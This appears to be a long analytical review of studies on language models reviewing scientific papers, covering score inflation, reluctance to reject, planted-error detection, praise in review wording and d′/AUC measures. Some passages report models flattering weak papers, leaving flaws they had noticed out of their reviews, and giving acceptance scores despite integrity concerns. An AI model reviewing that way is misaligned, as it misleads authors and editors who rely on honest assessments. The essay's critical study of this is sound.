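| Reviewer | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Agreement on ICLR papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0.34 |
| OpenReviewer (8B) | 5.5 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 6.5 | 1.1 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.22 |

Gemma showed the familiar pattern of high ratings with little spread. Qwen's ratings were also high, but their spread was close to that of human ratings. DeepSeek's ratings had the widest spread but the lowest agreement with human ratings, because it gave 59% of papers an 8 and 15% a 2, and these extremes matched human opinion poorly. Its wide spread is therefore weak evidence of how much its ratings vary with quality.

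With the shorter prompt, DeepSeek gave an 8 to 93.1% of the papers and almost never went below 7. The standard deviation of its ratings fell from about 2.2 to 0.3 on the same papers. Qwen gave an 8 or a 9 to 88% of papers. The shorter prompt can't have held the models to each conference's scale, because a tenth of the papers came from NeurIPS 2025, where the highest possible rating was 6. This makes a comparison with human ratings unreliable here, but the drop in DeepSeek's standard deviation is far too large for the NeurIPS papers to explain.

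GPT-5 was the only model whose ratings agreed well between the two prompts, with an alpha of 0.76 on ICLR papers and 0.47 on NeurIPS papers. For the others, alpha was near zero or negative. Żurawicki and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt influenced those models' scores more than the papers did. That may be too strong, because alpha also falls when one set of ratings is uniformly higher. If the second prompt raised all of a model's ratings by two points, alpha could be low even though the model ranked the papers in the same order both times. Gemma's and Qwen's low agreement with human panels is ambiguous for the same reason, because both rated more than a point above the human average.

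GPT-5 and OpenReviewer showed neither inflation nor compression in these data, but their training may have helped. OpenReviewer was trained on conference reviews, and GPT-5 may have seen the reviews of older papers. Adding GPT-5 to the ICLR panels raised agreement by 0.023 for 2021 papers and by 0.004 for 2025 papers. We would expect this small drop in the gain if GPT-5 remembered some older reviews, but it could also be chance. Even on the 2025 papers, GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers about as well as they agreed with one another.

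### Criticism of accepted and rejected papers

A model that gives good and bad papers similar ratings might still criticise the bad ones more severely in its comments. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) looked for this difference in reviews of 600 papers from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. It tested five automated reviewing systems: SEA-E, CycleReviewer, DeepReview, Reviewer2 and TreeReview. At least four of them ran on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, which are small compared with commercial models.

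A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, extracted flaws from the human and generated reviews, checked them against the paper, and labelled each valid one critical or minor. Phan and colleagues pooled the valid flaws and scored each reviewer by the share of the pool it had found. Human reviewers found 4.9 percentage points more of the critical flaws and 1.8 points more of the minor flaws on rejected papers than on accepted ones. None of the five systems showed a significant difference for either kind of flaw.

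Phan and colleagues conclude that the systems apply "an essentially uniform standard" whatever the merit of the paper. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it. The systems' scores for critical flaws varied far more from paper to paper than the human scores did, with standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.33 compared with 0.16. With 404 accepted and 196 rejected papers, a gap between the two groups as large as the one in the human scores would be only about two standard errors for these systems, and would probably not have been significant after the correction for testing several measures.

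The measure could also hide a difference. If rejected papers have more critical flaws, a system that finds the same share of flaws in every paper will list more of them for rejected papers. An author or area chair would then see harsher criticism even though the score had not changed.

A long list of valid flaws can be a poor guide to whether to accept a paper. Reviewer2 found 64% of the pooled critical flaws, while the human reviews found 31%, but the share it found was not significantly higher on rejected papers. A rating depends on two different skills, finding flaws and judging how much they matter to the paper as a whole.

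### An honest but poorly informed reviewer

Sycophancy can narrow the range of a reviewer's ratings, since a reviewer who wants to please will avoid low ones. An honest reviewer who learns little from reading a paper will also give ratings in a narrow range.

Suppose that the quality of submissions, measured in rating points, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The reviewer reads a paper and forms an impression *x*, which is the true quality plus a random error. Let *r* be the reliability of the impression, meaning the share of its variance that comes from true quality. The reviewer's best estimate of the paper's quality is

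μ + *r*(*x* − μ).

If *r* is 1, the reviewer should trust the impression completely. If *r* is 0, the impression contains no information and every paper should get the average rating. For values in between, the reviewer should move each impression part of the way towards the average, because an extreme impression is partly error.

The impressions have a standard deviation of σ/√*r*, because error adds to the variation in the papers' true quality. Multiplying by *r* gives the standard deviation of the estimates, √*r* × σ. With σ = 1.5 and *r* = 0.1, the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.47. The slope of ratings against true quality is *r*, which is lower than the ratio of their standard deviations, √*r*. Two papers whose true quality differs by three points therefore receive ratings that differ by 0.3 on average.

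This caution changes the reviewer's ranking of papers only through rounding. If μ is 5, about 84% of these ratings would round to 5 on ICLR's older scale, and most of the rest would round to 6.

Human reviewers apparently don't shrink their ratings in this way. If we treat the human agreement of 0.34 in *PRAIB* as a rough measure of reliability, most of the human spread of 1.6 points is disagreement between reviewers. A reviewer who was as well informed as a typical human and always reported a best estimate would have a spread of about 0.34 × 1.6, or 0.5 points. That is narrower than the spread of any model in the study by Bonifazi and colleagues. A narrower spread than the human one therefore doesn't show that a model is agreeable or has worse judgement.

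Weak evidence could also explain why prompts had such large effects. When *r* is small, almost every rating is close to μ, so anything that changes what the model treats as an average paper moves all its ratings together. DeepSeek's near-uniform 8s under the shorter prompt fit this explanation, but its mixture of 8s and 2s under the longer prompt does not.

Poor information can't explain a high average rating. A poorly informed but honest reviewer with a correct idea of the average submission would overrate weak papers and underrate strong ones, and the two errors would balance. GPT-4o mini's averages are consistent with this, since they were within 0.2 points of the human ones at both conferences. GPT-4o's are not, because it rated even accepted ICLR 2025 papers about 0.7 points higher than human reviewers did. Either its estimate of the average submission was too high, perhaps because the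 papers it was trained on were mostly published ones, or something else raised its ratings.

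## Reluctance to recommend rejection

A verdict depends on both the rating and the threshold for acceptance, and a model can misjudge either. Some researchers ask a model for a verdict, while others infer one from its rating. ICLR 2026 placed the threshold between 4 and 6. The medians that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez reported therefore imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated at least half of the 100 rejected papers in their sample above the threshold. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated at least half of them below it, so reluctance to reject, like score inflation, depends on the model.

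Models also give verdicts in their comments without being asked. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) examined 50 reviews of ICLR papers from each of three models, using a prompt that didn't require a decision. Phrases such as "highly recommend", "suitable for publication" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of the Llama model's reviews, 21 of the Qwen model's, 16 of the GPT model's (32%) and 44 of 192 human reviews (23%). With so few reviews, the GPT model's rate is not clearly different from the human rate. The count also mixes verdicts with praise, since a reviewer can call a contribution significant and still want the paper rejected.

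### Six OpenAI models and 137 manuscripts

Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, asked language models for verdicts on 137 manuscripts from PeerRead, a public collection of papers and reviews. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini each accepted more than 98% of them. Verma and Landrum attribute this "yes-bias" to the values these models express. The acceptance rates of o3 and GPT-5 were close to the human rate of about 67%. OpenAI trained o1, o3-mini, o3 and GPT-5 to reason at length before answering, so that kind of training doesn't by itself remove the bias.

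The manuscripts are probably submissions to the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018) lists exactly 137 papers from that meeting, 88 accepted (64%) and 49 rejected. *NLPeer* (2022) has 136 papers from the same meeting and gives an acceptance rate of 67%. The human rate in Verma and Landrum's study may therefore come from the conference's decisions. It could also be the share of papers that the human reviewers favoured, since Verma and Landrum compared the models with the human reviews.

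Either way, about two-thirds of the sample counted as acceptable, whereas ICLR accepted 27.4% of submissions in 2026. A model that approves everything will be right much more often on this sample than on a typical batch of submissions.

According to Verma and Landrum, all six models performed extremely poorly on accuracy, precision and recall. In their usual sense, these measures are:

- **Accuracy:** the share of all verdicts that match the human ones.
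- **Precision:** the share of the papers accepted by the model that humans also accepted.
- **Recall:** the share of the papers accepted by humans that the model also accepted.

By these definitions, the four most lenient models can't have had poor recall. A model that approves more than 98% of 137 papers rejects at most two. If humans accepted 88, its recall is at least 86 out of 88, or 98%. Verma and Landrum probably calculated recall differently, perhaps by calculating it separately for accepted and rejected papers and averaging the two. A model that rejects at most two papers correctly rejects at most 2 of the 49 that humans rejected, so its average recall would be close to 50%, the same as guessing.

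The results for o3 and GPT-5 are more instructive because their acceptance rates looked reasonable. Suppose a conference accepts 67 of 100 papers, and a model also accepts 67 but picks them at random. The model has exactly the right acceptance rate but no ability to tell good papers from bad. About 45 of its acceptances and 11 of its rejections will match the conference's decisions, for an accuracy of 56%. A model that accepts all 100 papers will have an accuracy of 67%.

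An acceptance rate close to the human one shows only that the model's threshold is in a reasonable place relative to its own scores. To find out whether the model accepts the right papers, researchers have to compare its verdicts with the human ones paper by paper.

### Small models before and after training on human reviews

Two smaller models were even more lenient. For *Re²*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 19,926 papers and 70,668 human reviews from 24 conferences and 21 workshops, and set aside 1,000 papers for testing. They used the originally submitted version of each paper, so revisions can't explain any leniency in the results.

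Without further training, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B accepted every test paper. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on the remaining papers and reviews. They also tested four models that other researchers had built for reviewing. The last column of the table is calculated from precision, recall and the share of test papers that had been accepted (60.2%). It is approximate because the published figures are not exactly consistent.

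| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before tuning | 60.2% | 60.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before tuning | 60.2% | 60.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after tuning | 63.2% | 73.7% | 63.7% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after tuning | 62.0% | 72.3% | 62.2% | 52% |
| SEA-E | 66.2% | 66.7% | 91.7% | 83% |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 67.9% | 65.8% | 84.4% | 77% |
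| OpenReviewer-8B | 59.8% | 70.9% | 53.6% | 45% |
| CycleReviewer-8B | 54.2% | 73.4% | 33.3% | 27% |

Tuning raised accuracy by only two or three percentage points, but this understates the change because a model that accepts every paper already scores well when most of the papers were accepted. After tuning, Llama accepted about 64% of the accepted papers and somewhat more than a third of the rejected ones. If we treat its verdict as a score of 0 or 1, its AUC rose from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to about 0.63, which is still weak.

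The benefit would be easier to see at a more selective venue. If a conference accepted 27% of submissions, a model that accepted everything would have a precision of 27%. A model that accepted 64% of the good papers and 36% of the bad ones would have a precision of about 40%, so most of its acceptances would still be mistakes.

Tuning could have taught the models roughly how often reviewers accept papers and which papers they accept. Learning only how often would have lowered the models' acceptance rate without raising the AUC, so they must also have learned something about which papers reviewers accept. They may already have been able to distinguish some of these papers before tuning. When a model accepts every paper, its decisions don't show whether it rated some more favourably than others, but a higher acceptance threshold might have shown this.

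SEA-E and CycleReviewer show that a model's acceptance rate is a poor guide to how well it distinguishes accepted papers from rejected ones. SEA-E accepted about three times as many papers as CycleReviewer, but the AUC of both models' verdicts comes to roughly 0.6. Most of SEA-E's mistakes were accepting papers that had been rejected, while most of CycleReviewer's were rejecting papers that had been accepted. Both models were built for reviewing, so specialised training doesn't guarantee a particular level of strictness.

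Zhang and colleagues see the untuned models' behaviour as a common flaw of language models, "a tendency to please humans without criticism". Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. A model that couldn't judge the papers and answered "accept" by default would have produced the same results.

### GPT-4o as area chair

GPT-4o was one of the models that approved nearly everything in Verma and Landrum's study, but it was much stricter when Sharma and colleagues gave it the area chair's job. They started with 300 randomly chosen ICLR 2025 papers and dropped 70 that had no meta-review because they had been withdrawn. For each of the remaining 230, they gave GPT-4o the reviews, including the ratings, and a description of the rating and confidence scales, but not the paper itself. They told it to answer with 1 to accept or 0 to reject.

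| | ICLR accepted | ICLR rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o accepted | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| GPT-4o rejected | 63 | 123 | 186 |
| Total | 107 | 123 | 230 |

GPT-4o accepted 19.1% of the papers, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. The conference had accepted every paper that GPT-4o accepted, as well as 63 that GPT-4o rejected. GPT-4o agreed with the conference on 72.6% of the papers, compared with 53.5% for a rule that rejected everything.

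The conference's 46.5% acceptance rate is higher than ICLR's usual rate because withdrawn papers are missing. Their absence doesn't explain the gap between the conference and GPT-4o. If both had rejected all 70 withdrawn papers, the conference's acceptance rate would have been 36% and GPT-4o's would have been 15%.

As a reviewer, GPT-4o gave ICLR 2025 papers average ratings between 6 and 7, which is above the acceptance threshold, even when a human had rated them 3 or lower. As an area chair, it rejected all 123 papers that the conference had rejected, so it is not generally unwilling to reject papers. The contrast suggests that it is lenient when it has to find a paper's faults itself but becomes strict once someone else has listed them.

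If so, the model is lenient largely because it misses faults, or gives them too little weight until another reviewer points them out. Raising its threshold for acceptance would then not be enough to correct the leniency.

But GPT-4o may have reached its verdicts without relying on the listed faults, because it was also given the human ratings, which already predict most decisions. In a regression by Sharma and colleagues, one more point of average rating multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 28. A simple rule that accepted only papers with very high average ratings would also make few false acceptances and many false rejections. GPT-4o's perfect record on its 44 acceptances may therefore reflect the human reviewers' judgement more than its own.

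### Literal readings of the scale and other explanations

Sharma and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may interpret the rating scale differently from people who know the conference. ICLR 2025's form describes an 8 as "accept, good paper", but reviewers generally reserve it for very good papers. An area chair who took the descriptions literally might see a 6 as a weak endorsement and want 8s before accepting a paper. Human area chairs know they have to accept many papers with mostly 6s to fill the programme.

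The same literal reading could make GPT-4o generous as a reviewer. If it thought a paper was good enough to accept, it might choose an 8 because that score is labelled "accept", where an experienced human would give a 6. The same misunderstanding could therefore lead to both high ratings and strict final decisions.

Reading the rating labels literally could explain why GPT-4o gave an acceptable paper an 8 instead of a 6, but not why it judged weak papers acceptable. A literal reader who recognised that a paper was weak would give it a 5, or a 3 ("reject, not good enough"). GPT-4o's ratings of weak papers averaged above 6, so it must have judged many of them good enough to accept.

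GPT-4o also had less information than the area chairs, who could read the paper and the authors' replies. An area chair might know that the authors had answered an objection even if the reviewer hadn't raised the rating, while GPT-4o could mistake that objection for an unresolved one. The prompt also gave no indication of how many papers ICLR accepts, so GPT-4o had to guess how selective to be.

The two tasks also required different kinds of answers. As a reviewer, GPT-4o had to write a summary, then strengths, then weaknesses before giving a rating, while as an area chair it gave only a 0 or a 1. Writing a paper's strengths first might raise the rating that follows, although Sharma and colleagues did not test this.

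Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. The first would give GPT-4o the human comments without the ratings. If it remained strict, the faults listed in the comments would be enough to explain its verdicts, but if it became lenient, the ratings were probably responsible. The second would have GPT-4o decide using its own reviews. If it took ratings literally and required 8s for acceptance, it would reject papers it had rated 6, even though it had found few serious faults in them.

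Area chairs who use a language model don't seem to adopt GPT-4o's strictness. Sharma and colleagues estimated that up to 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews contained substantial model text. Across ICLR 2024 and 2025, papers with such meta-reviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than papers in the same research area with the same average and spread of ratings. This is equivalent to a rise in the chance of acceptance from 50% to about 55%. The published confidence interval (0.204 to 0.224 on the log-odds scale) seems too narrow for at most 19,076 papers, so the size of the effect is less certain than it appears.

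The model may not have caused these extra acceptances. Area chairs could be using it mostly for papers they have already decided to accept, because summarising favourable reviews is easier than justifying a rejection. Lenient area chairs might also be more likely to use a model. In either case, the area chair would have made the decision and used the model only to write it up.

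## Praise for weak papers and flaws that go unmentioned

GPT-4o gave weak papers acceptable ratings when it had to find their faults itself, but became strict once it had human reviews to read. A generous rating of this kind can arise in three ways. The reviewer may *miss* the flaw, may notice it but leave it *unreported*, or may report it and then *underweight* it in the rating. In terms of probabilities,

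P(flaw lowers the rating) = P(noticed) × P(reported if noticed) × P(counted if reported).

If those probabilities are 40%, 90% and 50%, the reviewer mentions 36% of flaws and lowers the rating for only 18%. Someone reading the review can't tell whether the reviewer missed the other 64% or noticed them and left them out.

Planted errors help show whether a model missed a flaw, noticed it but didn't report it, or reported it but gave it too little weight. Researchers insert an error into a paper and have the model review both the altered copy and the clean one. If the model mentions the error in its reviews but gives both copies the same average rating, it underweights the error. If it doesn't mention the error, researchers can search its working notes, when it keeps any, for signs that it noticed. They can also ask the model afterwards whether the altered passage is correct, but this is weaker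 evidence because the question draws attention to the passage. A model that finds fault with any passage it is asked about would pass this test, so researchers would need to ask about unaltered passages too.

### Errors that two open-weight models missed

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, which can read figures as well as text, review 165 papers from ICLR 2026. Human ratings averaged 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear acceptances. When the models received only the text, their average ratings were between 7.0 and 7.2 for all three groups.

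Revisions can't explain the high ratings of the rejected papers because, according to Alharbi, the public copy of a rejected paper is the one its reviewers read. The models rated from 1 to 10 rather than on ICLR's scale, which may account for some of the gap but would not explain why the ratings were flat.

Alharbi also inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers. Some made a number in the abstract contradict the results, some reversed a stated conclusion, and others misdescribed a figure. Evidence against each error remained in the paper, so a careful reader could have caught it. When asked for an ordinary review, the models detected 12.1% of the errors. Adding a one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%.

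| Model and input | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

The models could evidently recognise some errors that they hadn't named under the ordinary prompt. They may not have checked for these errors, or may have noticed them and said nothing. But they still missed about 78% of the errors when the prompt asked for this kind of check, and politeness is a poor explanation for that.

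The types of error caught also suggest that the models failed to notice most of the errors they did not report. Under the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, but neither model caught any reversed trends. An invalid p-value is visible within one sentence, whereas finding a reversed trend requires comparing the sentence with results elsewhere. A model that was withholding criticism would have no obvious reason to report invalid p-values but not reversed trends.

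Giving the models the figures made their reviews worse. Average ratings rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points for Qwen and by 0.1 to 0.2 for Pixtral. The odds of detecting an error were about 1.5 times as high without figures. When a figure was misdescribed, neither model reliably checked the description against the image. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the model had never received, although the review form had instructions to write "not assessable" when figures were missing.

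In this study, Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged whether each review had caught the errors. A human check of 63 of its judgements confirmed 92.1% of them, so the overall detection rates are probably about right. The comparison between the two models is less reliable, because Pixtral may more easily spot errors that it proposed itself.

The planted errors were also small contradictions, whereas the papers that humans rated 3.4 presumably had larger problems. The low detection rate suggests that the models read superficially, but it doesn't show that they missed the reasons ICLR rejected those papers.

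### Newer models and longer instructions

Both of these models are old by current standards, and the best newer ones find far more errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and affected citations, numbers, mathematics and the general argument. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other set out what to check in 978 lines. The table gives the share of errors detected.

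| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short prompt, Gemini did no better than Alharbi's much older models did on a different set of errors, so a newer model isn't necessarily more careful. Gemini had written the errors in the machine-learning papers itself, so the problem wasn't that the errors were unfamiliar.

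A reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch every error, so detection rates mean little without a count of false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore also had each system review clean copies. In astrophysics, panels of models and automated checks judged fewer than 9% of the commercial models' objections clearly false. In machine learning, the long prompt detected more errors but also raised the share of false objections for all three models, to between 11.5% and 22.7%. A human checked the detection results for only one paper.

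In another part of the study, Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work in several steps and run programs. With the short prompt, the model read the astrophysics papers and replied without running any programs, and it detected 28.8% of the errors. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts and detected 61.0%. The model seems to have missed some errors with the short prompt because it never did the calculations needed to find them.

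Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was also the model that overrated rejected papers in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's comparison. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are closely related to the two models that found more errors here, rated those papers about as human reviewers did. Gemini may overrate weak papers partly because it misses their flaws, but the evidence comes from separate studies with different prompts.

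OpenReviewer is a reason not to rely on this link. In *PRAIB*, this 8-billion-parameter model's ratings had almost the same mean and spread as human ratings. But the model detected only 1.1% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning. Its training on conference reviews may have taught it which ratings different sorts of papers receive, but not how to check a paper's claims.

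### Omissions and lack of novelty

Unlike most planted errors, many real weaknesses aren't located in a particular sentence or equation. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what the paper should have contained. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the totals may overstate the performance of systems that raise many objections.

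A lack of novelty is even harder to find by checking a paper's statements, because all of them may be true. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a paper that ICLR 2026 rejected but that AIPR, an automated first-pass scorer, gave a 77, in its upper band. The paper was well written and well executed, but the human reviewers objected to the idea itself, which one called "an arguably trivial combination of existing" techniques. If good writing can outweigh a weak contribution, authors could raise a score by rewriting the paper without improving the research. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but tests with planted errors would not reveal it.

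### Errors that a system noted but left out

Most of these studies look only at the finished review, so they can't distinguish a flaw the model missed from one it noticed but didn't report. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) makes this distinction possible with a system that, as it reads, logs the paper's claims and its own open questions and findings. The system marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified, and every strength or weakness in the final review has to refer to entries in the log.

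Fang and colleagues tested ProReviewer and other systems on 115 papers from a dataset that Dycke and Gurevych (2025) created for *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. Each paper contained one edit that broke the logic connecting its findings, results and conclusions. An error counted as detected only if the review mentioned it among the weaknesses. ProReviewer, which runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, detected 27% of the errors. The best of the other systems used a 397-billion-parameter model and detected 21%.

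ProReviewer logged some of the errors that it failed to report, which is direct evidence that a system can record a flaw and still leave it out of the review. Fang and colleagues list this among several common causes of failure, along with overlooked numerical inconsistencies and mistakes about the direction of cause and effect. Without a count, we can't say how much of the missing 73% it explains.

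A reviewer may leave out an error for reasons other than reluctance to criticise. ProReviewer may have judged the error unimportant or lost track of it among the other entries in its log. A human audit of 120 points from its reviews found that the log supported 98.3% of them. Because the audit covered only points that had reached the reviews, it could not show how many serious findings had been left in the log.

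### Praise in the wording of a review

Extravagant praise such as Gemini's at Agents4Science is hard to interpret without knowing how common it is. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* counted phrases in ICLR reviews and found wording such as "highly recommend" in nearly all of Llama 4 Scout's reviews, but much less often in those by Qwen3-VL-235B, GPT-5 and human reviewers.

These counts aren't adjusted for review length. Human reviews averaged 454 words, and 23% of them contained such a phrase. Reviews from Llama, Qwen and GPT-5 averaged 1,893, 2,579 and 3,447 words. If the phrases appeared at the same rate per word as in human reviews, we would expect at least one in about 66% of Llama's reviews, 77% of Qwen's and 86% of GPT-5's. The actual shares were 94%, 42% and 32%. Praise probably doesn't grow in proportion to length, but by this measure only Llama's reviews were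 more effusive than the human ones.

The same models reviewed 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. Llama used at least one of a similar set of phrases in 30 reviews, Qwen in 22 and GPT-5 in 3, while 20 of 96 human reviews contained one. The journal had published all of these papers, so some praise was deserved, but Llama's was often empty. One of its reviews ended with 64 short sentences of praise in a row, and four others broke down in a similar way. That looks more like a fault in generating text than a considered opinion of the paper.

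The ratio of weaknesses to strengths is more informative than stock phrases. Human reviews contained 2.3 weaknesses for every strength, compared with 1.6 for GPT-5, 0.8 for Qwen and 0.6 for Llama. The weaknesses in Llama's reviews often included requests for a more detailed analysis or a test of hyperparameter sensitivity (how much the results depend on the chosen settings), which would apply to almost any machine-learning paper. A review can therefore contain criticism without identifying what is wrong with the particular paper.

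A model can write mildly worded reviews and still give high ratings. Qwen used the stock phrases in fewer than half of its ICLR reviews, but its average rating was 7.9, the same as Llama's. The human average for those papers was 4.3.

### Sound criticism and generous ratings

Some systems find serious flaws and explain them well. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could search the web and inspect any code submitted with a paper.

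The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0 to 2) | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
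| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but its correct criticisms were more often important. The other two agents did not differ significantly from the top-rated human on the combined measure.

The comparison may favour the agents. Each could raise at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit, and a reviewer who lists only the five most important points will have a higher average. The agents also had to support each criticism with quotations. But Kim, Yoon and colleagues later let an agent running on GPT-5.4 raise up to 15 points, and the share of its points that passed all three tests did not fall, according to a model that stood in for the scientists.

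Although the agents' criticisms were good, the three agents together raised only 59.2% of the human criticisms that had passed all three tests. A single agent raised about 27% of another reviewer's points, but a second human raised only about 26%, so it is not unusual for a reviewer to miss most of what a colleague finds.

The scientists rarely found these agents too lenient. They most often complained that an agent had treated normal practice in the field as a flaw, and next most often that its demands were too harsh or out of scope. Gemini 3.0 Pro's criticisms were about as good as the top-rated human's, although its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gave generous ratings at ICLR. Kim, Yoon and colleagues did not ask the agents for ratings, so we can't tell from their study whether the same agent would criticise a paper well and still overrate it.

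In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT-5 both praised weak papers and left flaws unmentioned. Across the two venues, it raised 46% of the human reviewers' concerns that were classed as essential, meaning that the paper's conclusions or its acceptance depended on resolving them. It raised 34% of the less serious concerns and 12% of the minor ones. This coverage was partly due to volume, since GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per review and human reviewers raised 11. When the number of concerns was equalized, GPT-5 covered about as many as a human reviewer did. Yet it gave the ICLR papers an average rating of 6.8, while human reviewers gave them 4.3.

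The two averages are on different scales, because the prompt used an older NeurIPS-style scale from 1 to 10, so the descriptions of the ratings are a better guide. On that older scale, a 6 meant a weak accept with "no major concerns" and a 7 meant accept. GPT-5 gave the rejected papers an average of 6.41, so it typically recommended acceptance.

That doesn't prove that GPT-5 underweighted the flaws it found. Its ratings exceeded the human ones by 2.76 points on rejected papers and by 2.11 on accepted papers, so most of the excess applied to both groups. Either GPT-5 started from a generous idea of the average paper or it gave too little weight to weaknesses that nearly all papers share. Only about 0.65 points were specific to rejected papers, and some of that difference arises because the human ratings helped decide which papers ICLR rejected.

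The order of the questions may also have raised the ratings. GPT-5 had to grade soundness, presentation and contribution before it listed any weaknesses, and it gave the overall rating with its earlier answers in context. With other prompts, it rated papers much less favorably. Its average rating was close to the human average in *PRAIB* and amounted to a rejection at Agents4Science.

A reviewer can also reasonably give a high rating to a paper they seriously criticise. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* quotes a human reviewer who called a paper's theory "a bit specious" but still rated it 10, and ICLR accepted the paper as an oral. The reviewer evidently thought the paper's strengths mattered more. To show that a reviewer gives a flaw too little weight, researchers need a flaw that no strength could offset.

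Language-model reviewers sometimes give acceptance-level scores to papers whose integrity they question. *BadScientist* (2025) had OpenAI models review fabricated papers. When o3 raised an integrity concern, it still gave an acceptance-level score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the set of papers. The figures were 50% to 100% for o4-mini and 0% to 75% for GPT-4.1, and these extremes suggest that some sets contained only a few such cases. A good idea can justify accepting a paper with a missing experiment, but not one with fabricated results. These scores are hard to defend unless the models raised their concerns only as questions for the authors to answer.

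## What leniency does to a review's power to discriminate

A reviewer who overlooks flaws, or gives them too little weight, rates weak papers too highly. A conference can still use the ratings if strong papers outscore weak ones by enough to be distinguished from the noise in the scores.

### d′ and AUC

Psychologists who study detection tasks such as airport security distinguish between a person's ability to tell two groups apart and the threshold they set. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes such decisions in two steps. The screener forms an impression of how strongly the image suggests a target, then decides that a target is present if the impression passes a threshold. A screener who stops few bags may see too little in the images or may have set the threshold too high. A reviewer's score corresponds to the screener's impression.

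The standard measure of how well the impressions separate two groups is d′ ("d-prime"), the gap between the group means divided by their spread:

d′ = (average score of strong papers − average score of weak papers) / spread.

The spread is the standard deviation of scores within each group, which the formula assumes is the same for both.

To get from d′ to AUC, draw one strong paper and one weak paper at random. The strong paper scores higher by d′ × spread on average. Both scores vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × spread. If the scores follow normal distributions, the strong paper scores higher with probability

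AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. A d′ of 0 gives an AUC of 0.5, a d′ of 1 gives 0.76, and a d′ of 2 gives 0.92. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) contains a short proof that also covers groups with different spreads.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change AUC, whatever the distribution. If a strong paper outscored a weak one before, it still does when both gain three points, and papers that tied still tie.

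In the simple model of a score, adding a constant to every score changes only the intercept *a*. A lower slope *b* brings the group averages closer together, so d′ falls unless the noise shrinks in proportion.

### One threshold and three reviewers

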